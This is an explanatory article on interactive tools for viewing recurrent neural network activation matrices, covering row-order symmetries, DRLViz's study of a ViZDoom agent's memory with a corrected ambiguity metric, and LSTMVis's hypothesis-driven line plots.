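# Interactive tools for viewing neural network activations over time

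## What an activation matrix is and how interactive tools display it

An activation matrix is a table of a neural network's internal values as it processes a sequence. Each row holds the values of one unit, a single component of the network's internal vector, and each column holds the values at one time step, such as a word, a video game frame or a pen stroke. Since about 2016, researchers have built interactive programs that draw these tables and let developers filter the rows, select parts of them and reorder them, in the hope of finding out what the network has stored and where.

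### From the update rule to the matrix

Most of these programs grew up around recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In symbols, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)): the new hidden state depends on the previous one and on the current input x(t). Nothing else comes down from the past, so anything the network uses from ten steps ago must sit somewhere in h(t−1). The plainest version, as Ming, Cao and colleagues write it in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), is

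h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + V x(t)).

W and V are tables of weights that the network learned in training, and tanh maps each component separately into the range between −1 and 1.

A toy network with three units is enough to build a matrix by hand. Suppose the input is 1 when an agent picks up a key and 0 otherwise, and the hidden state starts at zero.

- The event unit computes tanh(2x(t)), so it reacts only to the present input.
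- The flag unit computes tanh(2 × its own previous value + 2x(t)), so it feeds itself.
- The echo unit computes tanh(−2 × the event unit's previous value).

The agent picks up the key at step 2, so the inputs are 0, 1, 0, 0. At step 1 every unit stays at zero, and the first column is all zeros. At step 2 the event and flag units jump to tanh(2), about 0.96, while the echo unit stays at zero because the event unit was at zero one step earlier. At step 3 the event unit falls back, the flag unit holds itself up at 0.96, and the echo unit swings to −0.96. By step 4 only the flag unit is still active. Side by side, the four columns make the activation matrix:

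| Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | 0 |

Each column shows the whole hidden state at one moment, and each row shows one unit's activation over time. Developers look for rows like the flag row, which appears to record a yes-or-no fact (whether the agent has the key). The units in a real network don't come with labels like those in the left-hand column.

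It also comes with more machinery. The two common designs are the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, and the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, and Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out the equations for both. An LSTM keeps two vectors, a memory vector c and a hidden vector h:

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g, and h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t)).

The sign ⊙ means unit-by-unit multiplication. The vector g holds the proposed new content. The gates i, f and o hold numbers between 0 and 1 that control, respectively, how much new content enters each unit, how much old content remains and how much appears in h. A GRU has only one vector, which it updates by blending the old value with a new candidate, but the designer of an LSTM display must choose which vector to draw. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, found the memory vector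 easier to work with. They call a single unit a "hidden state", while Karpathy and colleagues call it a "cell" and other papers use "element" or "dimension".

Real matrices are much larger than the toy one. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) examines a game-playing agent with 128 units. One episode (a complete run in its environment) can last 525 steps, and a matrix of that episode contains more than 67,000 numbers.

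### Two kinds of time

The columns of an activation matrix are time steps within one sequence. The weights are the same in every column, and only the hidden state changes. The weights change over a separate timescale, during training, and developers save copies of them called training checkpoints. Running each checkpoint on the same sequence produces a new activation matrix.

Time on a chart's axis can mean progress through training or the steps of a trained network's run. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, separates visualization during training from visualization afterwards. Systems for use during training mostly redraw summary curves, such as error and accuracy, after each pass over the data. Jaunet and colleagues use the same distinction to place their own tool, DRLViz, which shows a trained agent's hidden states through an episode. DQNViz, an earlier system, follows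 the training of game-playing agents without memory, and RNNbow displays the gradients, the correction signals that training computes.

### The order of the rows is arbitrary

The event unit did not have to come first in the toy network. A developer could list the units in any order without changing what the network computes, as long as they reordered the weights to match.

The proof takes a few lines. Let P be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the components of a vector. Replace W by PWPᵀ and V by PV, and suppose the previous hidden state has already become Ph(t−1). Because PᵀP leaves every vector alone, and because tanh acts on each component separately,

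tanh(PWPᵀ · Ph(t−1) + PV x(t)) = P tanh(W h(t−1) + V x(t)) = Ph(t).

So the new hidden state is the old one with its entries reordered. If the output is Uh(t), replacing U with UPᵀ gives UPᵀPh(t) = Uh(t), which is the same output. Reordering doesn't change the starting state because it is all zeros, so the same reasoning applies at every time step.

The shuffle must apply to both the rows and the columns of W, since each unit both sends and receives. In the toy network, the echo unit's weight of −2 is in row 3, column 1, and it must move to row 1, column 3 when the event and echo units swap places. If a developer moved only the rows, the echo unit would take its input from itself.

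Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, give this rule for recurrent networks of several layers and remark that hidden layers "have no canonical ordering". *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) contains a proof. For an LSTM, according to *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024), the same permutation must be applied to the rows of all eight weight matrices, all eight bias vectors, the columns of the four hidden-to-hidden matrices and the matching columns of the next layer. The point is almost trivial for a network without recurrence, because the layer's output is a sum over units and does not depend on their order, as the algebra in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows.

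The rows for three units can be arranged in six orders, and the rows for 128 units in more than 10²¹⁵. If a tool draws the rows in the order in which the computer happens to store them, whether two rows are adjacent carries no information. The columns, however, follow the natural order of the time steps.

A unit's sign is arbitrary too. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the sign flip among the symmetries of tanh networks, since reversing the signs of the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. The choice of sign affects any drawing that shows positive as blue and negative as red, and it also affects measures of similarity. In the toy matrix, the straight-line distance between the flag and echo rows is 2.35, while the event row is 1.36 from each, so the natural arrangement puts the event unit in the middle. Flipping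 the echo unit's sign makes all three distances 1.36, and then no arrangement is better than another. Carter, Ha, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*, dealt with this by flipping every mostly negative unit before sorting the 500 rows of their heat map.

The rows themselves can still be meaningful, because a permutation moves whole rows without mixing them. Zhao and colleagues show that in a purely linear network, any invertible mixture of the units would work as well as the original units, so a single row would have no special status. Applying tanh to each unit separately rules out most such mixtures.

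### Before the interactive tools

If the stored order carries no information, a developer can choose a better one. People reordered tables long before neural networks. In the late nineteenth century, the Egyptologist Flinders Petrie shuffled strips of paper to work out the chronology of graves. *Revisiting Bertin Matrices* (Perin, Dragicevic and Fekete, 2014) describes the best-known method, developed by the French cartographer Jacques Bertin. He turned each number in a table into a small physical tile with a visual pattern and mounted the tiles on a device with rods that unlocked either the rows or the columns. The analyst moved a striking row to the edge, placed similar rows next to it and opposite rows at the far end, then did the same with the columns. Repeating this process could take weeks. Reordering meets Bertin's aim to "simplify without destroying" because it keeps every number.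 In an activation matrix, however, a developer can freely reorder only the rows.

The closest precedent is work by Karpathy and colleagues, who trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. They then printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one unit, from red at −1 to blue at +1. Each picture is in effect one row of an activation matrix, laid out over the text. One unit starts high at the beginning of a line and decays until the next line break. Others switch on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation unit held its value over about 230 characters, although training had backpropagated errors through only 100. The pictures show that such units exist in a network trained on real text, but they are selected examples and don't show how many of the other units can be interpreted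 this way.

### Ways of drawing and selecting

A heat map draws the whole matrix as a grid and colours each cell according to its value. It is compact because a row can be one pixel high, but people judge colour less exactly than position. Bertin argued that colour should not be used for numbers at all because colours have no natural order.

A line plot draws one line per unit, with time on the horizontal axis and the unit's value on the vertical axis. Values are easier to read, and there is no row order to choose because all the lines share the same axes. With hundreds of units, however, the lines cover one another.

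A projection turns each long vector into a point, usually in two dimensions, and is meant to place similar vectors close together. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE is designed to preserve each point's near neighbours. Each point represents a moment if the vectors are columns, or a unit if they are rows. Projecting the rows to a single dimension produces an ordering, which Carter and colleagues used to sort their heat map.

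Tools usually combine several of these displays. In coordinated views, a selection in one display also applies to all the others. A developer might select a stretch of time on the heat map and see the same moments highlighted on a map showing the agent's route.

Users commonly make the selection by brushing or with a lasso. Brushing means dragging across a display to pick out a range, such as steps 40 to 60. A lasso is an outline drawn freehand around points, and it suits projections, where the interesting groups seldom fit a rectangle. Heer and Shneiderman, in *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis*, point out that a tool can store either the selected items or the condition that picked them out, such as "above 0.5 between steps 40 and 60". The tool can run a stored condition again on new data.

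Heer and Shneiderman also distinguish two kinds of ordering. Plain sorting ranks rows by a score computed for each row on its own. In the toy matrix, the flag unit ranks first by average size of activity, at 0.72, and the event and echo units tie at 0.24 although they do different things. Seriation, or similarity ordering, compares rows with one another and places similar rows next to each other.

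### Where to begin

These tools belong to a field called visual analytics. *What is Visual Analytics?*, a University of British Columbia page, traces the term to a 2005 publication by James Thomas and Kristen Cook. The European project VisMaster, whose handbook is *Visual Analytics* (2010), defined the field as combining automated analysis with interactive visualization to understand very large and complex data and make decisions based on it.

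The field's most familiar rule comes from Ben Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user sees the entire collection, enlarges the interesting part, removes the rest, and only then asks for details. Shneiderman printed the line ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it, and called it only a starting point.

VisMaster proposed analysing the data first and then showing the important parts, because an overview of a massive dataset can lose the interesting patterns and leave the user with no clue where to zoom. Heer and Shneiderman themselves acknowledge that starting with an overview is not always wise. A lawyer preparing for trial, for example, searches for the relevant cases and works outward from them rather than surveying the whole history of American court decisions.

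Tools for network activations fall into similar groups. DRLViz first shows the whole matrix. LSTMVis starts from a developer's hypothesis that the network is tracking something in a particular stretch of text. Ming and colleagues' RNNVis is one of the tools that group or transform the units before drawing anything. Some tools for language models don't use units as rows and instead show either the model's successive predictions or learned features. These features are directions in the space of activations that a second model has found.

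Which of these is the better starting point depends on four questions. Does grouping similar rows reveal structure in the network, or would almost any matrix look orderly if its rows were grouped this way? When a developer lassoes a cluster of points, does the cluster correspond to a real state of the network? Does a single row mean anything, and does the network use it? Do model developers accomplish more with these tools than without them?

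## Showing the whole matrix first: DRLViz and the memory of a game-playing agent

A developer who begins with the whole activation matrix does not have to guess what the network has stored. This matters for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves through trial and error guided by rewards. Nobody specifies what such an agent should keep in its hidden state, and a reward can arrive long after the decisions that led to it. A left turn at step 200 may depend on an object that appeared at step 150. If a tool showed only the steps around the turn, or only units preselected by some rule, the developer could easily miss the connection.

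Jaunet and colleagues designed DRLViz to draw every unit at every step of an episode and let the developer decide how to reduce the display. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists DRLViz among only ten works that explain an agent's overall behaviour through visual analysis, fewer than for any other method of explaining that behaviour. Five of the ten, including DRLViz, are interactive toolkits.

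### The agent and its task

The agent plays in ViZDoom, a research simulator based on the 1990s video game *Doom*. Its task comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019), which presents a suite of 3D tasks that researchers can run without a supercomputer. Wolf also co-authored DRLViz.

The agent must collect four items in a fixed order: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue orb called a soul-sphere. If it picks up an item out of order, it dies and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode runs until the agent has all four items or reaches 525 steps. The walls, items and agent start in new random places in each episode, and the agent sees only the 90 degrees in front of it. It may well pass the soul-sphere early on, when touching it would be fatal, and need to find it again later.

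In the doctoral thesis *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, Jaunet (2022) reports that the agent gains a reward of 0.5 for each item it collects in the right order, loses 0.25 for failing and loses 0.0001 at every step. The step penalty adds up to about 0.05 over a full episode, a tenth of the reward for one item. Jaunet says the task should push the agent towards learning where objects are, because it rewards the agent for going back to things it has already seen.

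At each time step the network receives a colour image of 112 by 64 pixels. Three convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the image, reduce it to 32 grids of 10 by 4 numbers, and another layer turns these into a single list of features. A GRU with 128 units uses the features to update the hidden state. The last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for five actions: left, right, forward, forward-left and forward-right. During training the agent sometimes tries less probable actions to explore, but afterwards it always takes the most probable one.

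An episode that runs to the time limit produces an activation matrix of 128 rows and 525 columns. DRLViz draws it as a heat map, with blue for negative values, orange for positive values and grey for values near zero. Several of the published examples come from an earlier agent that had 512 units and an easier task.

### Why draw every value

The agent's last layer receives only the hidden state, so the 128 numbers in a column contain everything, past or present, that can affect the agent's choice at that step. A tool that hides rows before the developer has looked at them may hide the reason for the choice.

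Drawing the raw values also preserves their signs, which a display of absolute values would lose. Jaunet argues that a unit's positive and negative values may have different meanings within the network and lead to different decisions. Because of the symmetry of tanh networks, whether a given unit is blue or orange is arbitrary, but a change from blue to orange within one row is a real change in the network.

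Jaunet considered drawing gradients instead, which measure how strongly each unit influences the agent's next action, but decided against it. These gradients relate an action to the current hidden state, whereas DRLViz is meant to show behaviour over a whole episode. Drawing both would give the developer more information but make the display harder to use.

Letting software find the patterns may also narrow the search, so that experts miss behaviour they did not expect. Jaunet admits, in *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that exploring by hand is tedious and that pattern mining could shorten the work. But with the full matrix on the screen, the developer can hide rows and bring them back if hiding them was a mistake.

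Jaunet reads a strongly coloured row as important, arguing that modern training methods make high activations in unused units very unlikely. That is a reasonable expectation, but only an experiment on the network can confirm that a particular unit is important.

### From videos to four design goals

Jaunet and colleagues developed the tool over seven months, meeting 12 times with three experts in deep learning and reinforcement learning. The experts already examined their agents by recording videos of episodes, which showed the agent's view and the probabilities of its actions, and watching them to get a sense of its strategy. They also printed the network's internal values, sometimes only under certain conditions, such as when an item was in view, and looked for anything unusual.

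Both methods are slow, and they keep the behaviour apart from the numbers. A video shows the agent turning away from an item but not what changed in its hidden state, while a printout shows the change without the scene. From these practices and from earlier tools, Jaunet and colleagues drew four design goals:

- Show the agent's decisions over space and time, including the network's inputs and outputs.
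- Expose the internal structure of the memory, meaning the activation matrix.
- Connect the memory with time and decisions, and let the developer start from any of them: a moment, a place on the map, a row or a stretch of the route.
- Identify the units tied to a particular behaviour.

The DRLViz team first rebuilt the experts' video player as a baseline, then added the other views around it. *RLMViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes an early prototype that already had the heat map with its time slider. The prototype also let developers name stretches of an episode and join them into a state chart, a diagram of how one situation leads to another. Experts who tried it asked to use it more often in their routine work.

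### What a selection does in each view

A vertical marker crosses the heat map and every chart that shares its time axis. When the developer drags the marker or presses play, the camera image updates to show what the agent saw at the marked step, a bar chart shows the five action probabilities, and a triangle on a map shows where the agent was and which way it faced.

The developer can lay a saliency map over the camera image to highlight the parts the network responded to most. This is useful because an item can be in plain view and still have no visible effect on the network.

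The trajectory map shows the agent's route from above, with the items in its field of view drawn as coloured circles. When the user brushes an area of the map, DRLViz filters the heat map to the columns for every time step at which the agent was there. If the agent visited the place twice, the columns come from two separate stretches of the episode.

Another view projects the hidden states to two dimensions with t-SNE. Each dot is one column of the matrix, and the dot for the current step is red. A developer can lasso a group of dots to filter the heat map to the matching steps. This requires no knowledge of the game, since the developer can select dots that t-SNE has placed close together. However, such a group may not correspond to a real state of the network.

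Below the heat map, a stacked area chart draws the action probabilities for the whole episode, one colour per action. When the agent repeats an action many times, that action's colour fills the chart. Next to it are several timelines that Jaunet and colleagues call derived metrics. These come mostly from the simulator, which knows exactly where everything is:

| Derived metric | Range as printed | What it records |
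|---|---|---|
| Health | 0 to 100 | The agent's health in the game |
| Event | Yes or no | Whether the agent has just collected an item |
| Item in view | Yes or no | Whether an item lies within the field of view |
| Orientation to items | −45° to 45° | How far to the left or right an item lies |
| Variation | 0° to 30° | How much the agent has turned over two moves |
| Ambiguity | 0 to 1 | How undecided the agent is between actions |

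The developer can drag any of these timelines up and lay it over the heat map to see, for example, whether a row turns blue whenever "item in view" is on and is grey otherwise. The timelines need careful interpretation. High variation suggests that the agent is hesitating or turning around, and low variation suggests that it has a settled direction, but an agent stuck against a wall also has low variation because its actions no longer turn it.

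On the heat map, the developer can brush a range of time steps and choose a new row order from a menu. The menu offers four ranking criteria, such as how active a unit is or how much it changes, and a one-dimensional t-SNE ordering from Carter and colleagues' handwriting experiments. A new order can use the whole episode or only the brushed steps. Brushing vertically selects a few rows and enlarges them in a separate panel. The row order stays the same when the developer moves to another episode, so they can follow an interesting unit from one episode to the next. The evaluation used 20 recorded episodes.

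### An ambiguity scale that starts at 0.84

Ambiguity is the only one of these metrics meant to describe the agent's uncertainty, and its printed range is wrong. Jaunet and colleagues define it as 1 − V, where V is the variance of the action probabilities. V can't get anywhere near 1, although they are right that it lies between 0 and 1 because the probabilities add up to 1.

With n actions the average probability is always 1/n, so the variance is

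V = (1/n) Σ pᵢ² − 1/n².

V is largest when the agent is certain, with one probability at 1 and the others at 0. The squared probabilities then sum to 1, so V = 1/n − 1/n². For five actions, this is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16, and ambiguity therefore ranges from 0.84, when the agent is completely certain, to 1.

An agent that splits its probability evenly between two actions scores 0.94. An agent can score 0.9 by giving 83% to one action and splitting the rest equally among the other four, even though 0.9 sounds like near-total indecision. With the eight actions in the first version of the paper, the range is even narrower, from about 0.89 to 1. Using the sample variance, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, would only lower the minimum for five actions to 0.8.

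Moments can still be compared despite the error, because a higher score still means more evenly spread probabilities. But the error affects anyone who reads a score as an absolute value, and it would compress the curve into the top sixth of an axis drawn from 0 to 1. Dividing V by its maximum before subtracting fixes this, giving 1 − V/0.16 for five actions. The certain agent then scores 0, the one split evenly between two actions scores 0.625, and the fully undecided one scores 1.

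### Examples from the tool's designers

Jaunet and colleagues first demonstrated DRLViz on the 512-unit agent, which had to survive for 525 steps. Its health fell steadily, while health packs restored 20 points and poison vials took away 30.

In one example, the user sorted the rows by activity and found that fewer than 50 units were highly active throughout the episode. The user enlarged the top rows and dragged the timeline for "health pack in view" over them. Some of the rows were active when a pack was in view and inactive otherwise. For five steps, however, a pack was in view and these rows stayed grey. The user replayed those steps and saw that the saliency map did not highlight the pack either. The rows became active as soon as the map highlighted it, so the network had most likely not detected the pack until then. With only the simulator's timeline, the mismatch would have looked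 like an error in the hidden state.

Brushing the trajectory map revealed another puzzling move. The agent turned left towards health packs that were out of sight, although three were in view, all within eight steps' reach. Sorting the rows on that stretch brought up two units, one blue when the other was orange, that swapped colours as the agent turned from left to right. Two further units were active when the agent had to choose between packs. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the agent can act on packs it has seen earlier, as a hidden state should allow.

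In the longest example, the user loaded all the episodes, found two in which poison had killed the agent, and brushed the steps in which it took its last three vials. One unit's row was pale orange for most of the episode, turned blue when the agent took a vial, and then drifted back through grey to orange. The user interpreted this row as the agent's health, which the network never receives as an input. But the row did not change when the agent took the second-to-last vial. The replay showed the agent trying to dodge that vial and hitting it after the vial had left the field of view. Twenty steps later, with its health low, the agent took another vial along with a health pack and died. On this interpretation, the hidden state still represented the agent as healthy enough to survive the poison.

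The explanation shows well how the views work together, since it draws on the event timeline, the heat map, the saliency map and the video. It is less certain that the row tracks health, because health in this game never recovers without a health pack, while the row returned to orange gradually. A unit that reacts to poison and then fades would look much the same. Jaunet and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis. It could be tested by watching the row after the agent picks up a poison vial, since only a health unit should stay blue for as long as the agent finds no health packs.

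### The expert study

Three reinforcement learning researchers from two academic laboratories took part in the study. Each watched a 10-minute demonstration on the survival task, then spent 35 minutes using DRLViz to examine the 128-unit agent on the four-item task. According to Jaunet, they thought aloud as they worked. They then answered a questionnaire of open questions, such as which part of the tool was least useful, and discussed their answers. Each session lasted about an hour.

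Expert 1 selected the stretch between collecting the health pack and reaching the soul-sphere, and sorted the rows by how much they changed. Two units were blue throughout this stretch and grey for the rest of the episode, and the expert called them "flags". The expert concluded that they recorded that the agent had collected the health pack, and so led it to look for the soul-sphere next.

Expert 1 also noticed that the two units had become active four steps before the agent collected the pack. Because this activity came first, it may mark that the agent is about to reach the pack, or that its next target has changed, rather than record the collection. Jaunet's thesis reports that when the agent narrowly misses an item and loses sight of it, flag units can behave as though it had collected the item. Both details suggest that these units track the network's estimate of the agent's progress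 through its task, which can differ from what has happened in the game.

In the chart of action probabilities, Expert 1 noticed that the agent had done nothing but turn right for almost 15 steps. The replay showed it in a dead end, turning until it faced the other way. Later in the episode, it went back into the same dead end and escaped in the same way. The expert concluded that the hidden state did not encode the dead end, but the agent's return shows only that it did not use such a memory to stay away. Expert 1 also remarked that an agent close to the best strategy seldom meets dead ends and may therefore forget how to leave them. Someone training an agent could respond by, for instance, starting some training episodes in dead ends.

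Expert 2 sorted the rows by stability and isolated one unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack. It stayed active until the agent had collected both the red armour and the pack. The unit's activity did not depend on which items the agent already had, so the expert interpreted it as a flag for having seen the pack.

This expert then replayed an episode in which the agent came across the soul-sphere too early, before it had the red armour. The saliency map did not highlight the soul-sphere, and the heat map showed no visible change. When the agent met it again after collecting the other three items, the saliency map highlighted it, the activations changed and the agent moved towards it. Expert 2 at first thought that the agent had not perceived the soul-sphere the first time, but later concluded that it had deliberately ignored it. The first explanation implies that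 the convolutional layers failed to pass on information about the soul-sphere, while the second implies that the GRU received that information and discarded it. The display can't distinguish between these explanations because it shows the GRU's values but not the features that enter it.

### From a lasso to a row, and on to other episodes

Expert 3's analysis best shows the purpose of the coordinated views. The expert began with the t-SNE projection and lassoed a group of dots, which turned out to be consecutive time steps. The replay showed that they ran from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. Expert 3 interpreted the cluster as the objective of finding the first item.

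Expert 3 kept that selection and sorted the rows by stability. One unit was blue for the whole stretch, then turned orange when the green armour appeared and stayed orange until the end of the episode. It seemed to clearly indicate whether the agent had seen the green armour.

Expert 3 then looked at the same unit in other episodes. In one, it began grey, where Expert 3 would have expected blue from the first reading. The replay showed that the agent could see no armour at the start of this episode, whereas it had started the original one with the red armour in view. In another episode, the green armour was in view from the start and the unit was orange throughout. Expert 3 revised the reading and took the unit to record whether the agent had seen an armour of either colour. The unit also stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, even with the red one still in view, so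 the expert added that it encoded that collection too.

All of these observations fit a simpler description, in which the unit is grey when the agent has seen neither armour, blue when it has seen only the red one, and orange once it has seen the green one. Because it has three values, the unit is not a yes-or-no flag. The observations also give no reason to think it separately represents collection, since it was already orange before the agent picked anything up.

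This example supports two of the arguments for showing raw values. If DRLViz had drawn absolute values, blue and orange would have looked alike, and the unit would have seemed to switch on at the first armour of any colour and never change again. If the tool had reduced the matrix to a summary of the first episode, Expert 3 could not have gone back to the same row in the others. The example also shows that a single episode proves little. The first reading was simple and matched every step on the screen, but it was wrong. Expert 3 discovered the mistake in minutes because the episodes happened to start with different armours in view.

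No expert reported such a check for the other flag units. Jaunet acknowledges that experts need other tools to confirm or reject the hypotheses they form in DRLViz.

### What the experts thought of it

All three experts were positive about DRLViz. Experts 1 and 2 said it was easy to use, and Expert 3 felt "overwhelmed at first" but soon got used to it. Expert 3 also liked dragging the metrics over the heat map. The experts agreed that, in general, the agent pursues one item at a time and stores which items it has collected, not the positions of all the items it has seen.

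If that account is right, it matters to the task's designers, who meant to encourage the agent to learn positions. But the evidence for it is thin. Two of the units the experts singled out appeared to record items the agent had seen, not ones it had collected. A heat map also makes switches easier to find than positions, because viewers would notice a row that jumps from grey to blue but not a position spread across thirty slowly changing units.

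All three experts rated the t-SNE projection as the most useful view, and each used it to start exploring at least one episode. Of the results, this preference fits least well with a design that puts the matrix first. The full matrix can still serve as a starting point, since Expert 2 began the session by reordering the rows of the heat map. All three experts also needed the matrix to find the units they reported.

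Their complaints were about the steps that reduce the matrix. All three experts found the vertical zoom unintuitive and had trouble keeping the rows they wanted in view. Jaunet and colleagues concede that the tool therefore only partly meets their fourth goal, finding the units behind a behaviour. Expert 1 thought that zooming was of limited use with 128 rows and would matter more with 512. Expert 2 struggled to understand how the orderings worked, especially the one based on t-SNE, and Expert 3 did not fully understand how that one helped. They disagreed about the ranking criteria. Experts 2 and 3 preferred the one for stable units, which they expected to match the selected stretch, while Expert 1 preferred the one for changing units, reasoning that change carries information.

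The experts also suggested improvements. Expert 3 wanted to sort the rows by a derived metric, so that the units most related to an event, such as an item coming into view, would appear at the top. This would automate the comparison the experts were making by eye. Expert 3 also asked for a horizontal zoom, and Expert 1 asked for a brush that works in both directions at once and keeps the cells square.

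### Who the experts were

Expert 1 had designed both the network and the task, and Jaunet and colleagues call him their "primary collaborator to design and build DRLViz". So the person best placed to interpret the agent was testing a tool built partly to his own requirements. Elsewhere, Jaunet describes the three experts as coming from the same laboratory and taking no part in the design, which conflicts with the paper's more specific account. Jaunet writes in the thesis that, for such tools in general, it is harder to judge how a new user would adapt when an evaluator has helped with the design.

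The evaluation therefore rests on two outsiders, with 35 minutes each. Early reviewers of the paper called it a weak point. In a list of questions for a doctoral panel, Jaunet wrote that experts on such agents are scarce and asked how to design a stronger evaluation. The study also had no comparison group. Expert 1 found the dead end through the action chart and the replay, without using the heat map, so the experts' old method of watching videos might have revealed it too, but that method could not have revealed the armour unit.

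Jaunet's thesis also warns of confirmation bias, in which people look for reasoning that resembles their own and treat anything else as an artefact. Someone who knows that the task consists of four items in order will tend to look for units that count the items. Expert 3 also knew this but still gave up the first interpretation when other episodes contradicted it.

### How large a matrix fits on a screen

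A heat map stops working when its cells become smaller than a pixel. Jaunet and colleagues first put the limit at about 1,200 time steps and 800 units, and Jaunet's thesis raises the unit limit to 1,000. That is generous, since the team designed the interface for a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, where 1,000 rows would leave only 80 pixels of height for everything else. The agent in the study was well within the limits.

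Jaunet compares this with LSTMVis, which draws each unit as a line and so doesn't need a strip of pixels for each. DRLViz keeps the coloured rows because they make trends easier to spot and line up with the metrics below them.

File size is a second constraint. An episode averages about 30 megabytes because the tool stores camera images and saliency maps along with the activations. The developer's browser has to handle about 600 megabytes for twenty episodes.

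The tool also requires a network with a recurrent memory and a simulator that reports what is in view. Developers can load their own episodes if they supply the hidden states, positions, actions, probabilities and images in the expected format, but the derived metrics are specific to ViZDoom, and another simulator would need its own. A robot in a real building has no simulator to report which objects it is facing, so most of the timelines used to interpret the rows would be missing.

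### Proposed extensions

Jaunet and colleagues propose fitting longer episodes by merging neighbouring steps into summaries, or by lining up episodes on an event, such as the collection of an item, so that developers can compare what happens before and after it. With merging, the tool would no longer draw every value, at least until the developer zooms in. They also want to bring back the prototype's state charts, because the experts had no good way to share their findings.

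Jaunet describes an extended version, still in progress in 2022, in which developers can adjust the thresholds behind the metrics, such as how close an enemy must be to count as in view. They can also combine conditions from different views with AND and OR. For example, they could select all the steps at which the agent has high health, is in a certain part of the map and has both an enemy and an explosive barrel in view. The tool thus stores a selection as a condition of the kind Heer and Shneiderman describe. Developers can also mark a square on the camera image. The tool squeezes that square from every frame into a thin strip and sets the strips side by side under the heat map. Jaunet tried this version on an agent trained for combat in *Doom*.

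Further proposals would let developers intervene in training. The experts suggested freezing the weights of units that appear to encode something rare, such as the last item, so that further training does not erase it. Jaunet also proposes letting developers recreate situations in which an agent fails, such as two items in view at once, and add them to the next round of training. Both proposals depend on reading the rows correctly. As a first step, Jaunet and colleagues switched off chosen units and ran the agent again, which gives some evidence of whether single rows matter to the network at all.

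Other researchers have since built related systems. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names DRLIVE as another tool for agents with recurrent memory and VISITOR as a more general framework for exploring sequences of states.

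## Starting from a hypothesis: LSTMVis and the case against the heat map

A 525-step episode fits on a screen, but the text that a language model processes usually doesn't. Language-modeling datasets typically run to more than a million time steps, according to Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), who first described LSTMVis in *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*. For a layer of 650 units, the activation matrix then has at least 650 million cells, over 300 times the number of pixels on a 1,920-by-1,080 screen. But the developer of a language model can read the input and guess what the network should be tracking, such as an open bracket or a half-finished noun phrase.

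LSTMVis starts from that guess. The developer selects a passage, and the tool finds the units that stay active throughout it. It then searches the whole dataset for other passages where the same units are active. If those passages share the property the developer had in mind, they support the guess. If they have nothing in common, the developer can refine or drop the guess.

### Three objections to the heat map

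Strobelt and colleagues built seven prototypes, starting with a heat map of the hidden states. They abandoned the heat map for three reasons. It scales poorly as the number of units grows. It uses colour to encode the values, which matter most. And it draws attention to which units are neighbours, although the network makes no use of their order. The team also reports that global overviews revealed little on large datasets.

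LSTMVis replaces the heat map with a parallel coordinates plot, a line plot in which each time step has its own vertical axis, labelled with its word. When the developer hovers over a unit, the tool highlights that unit in every view.

The objection about row order is the strongest of the three, because the units are stored in an arbitrary order and a line plot has no rows to order. Someone who prefers a heat map has to find a meaningful order for the rows.

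The objection about scale is weaker, because line plots also become hard to read with many series. In *PlotTwist*, a tool for plotting measurements of many cells over time, Goedhart (2020) recommends line plots for up to about 20 series and heat maps for ten to several hundred. *Visualising and modelling changes in categorical variables in longitudinal studies* likewise notes that the many crossing lines in "spaghetti" plots hide the patterns, and describes "lasagne" plots as an alternative, with one coloured row per person.

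By these rules of thumb, nobody could read LSTMVis's full plot, and Strobelt and colleagues concede that it can be hard to understand directly. They give a limit of about 500 units, which is lower than both the 650 in each layer of their own language model and the limit of 800 to 1,000 rows given in the DRLViz paper. The line plot is usable because a selection reduces hundreds of lines to a handful. The plot also needs more width than a heat map, since each time step must have room for a word, while a heat map's column can be one pixel wide.

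### Colour or position

The objection to colour is based on experiments by William Cleveland and Robert McGill, who measured how accurately people read values from different kinds of marks. People were most accurate with position along a common axis and least accurate with colour. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ranking is a poor guide to how well a real chart works, because people seldom read off single values and instead look for patterns in the whole image.

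Reda and colleagues support this with experiments in which people had to find the odd one out among four colour-coded maps. In the first experiment, people did best with a rainbow scale, which visualization guidelines have long condemned, and worst with shades of blue. The rainbow's bands of colour divided each map into regions that were easy to compare. In the second experiment, the rainbow worked better when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, but a single-hue scale did when the difference was a small local feature.

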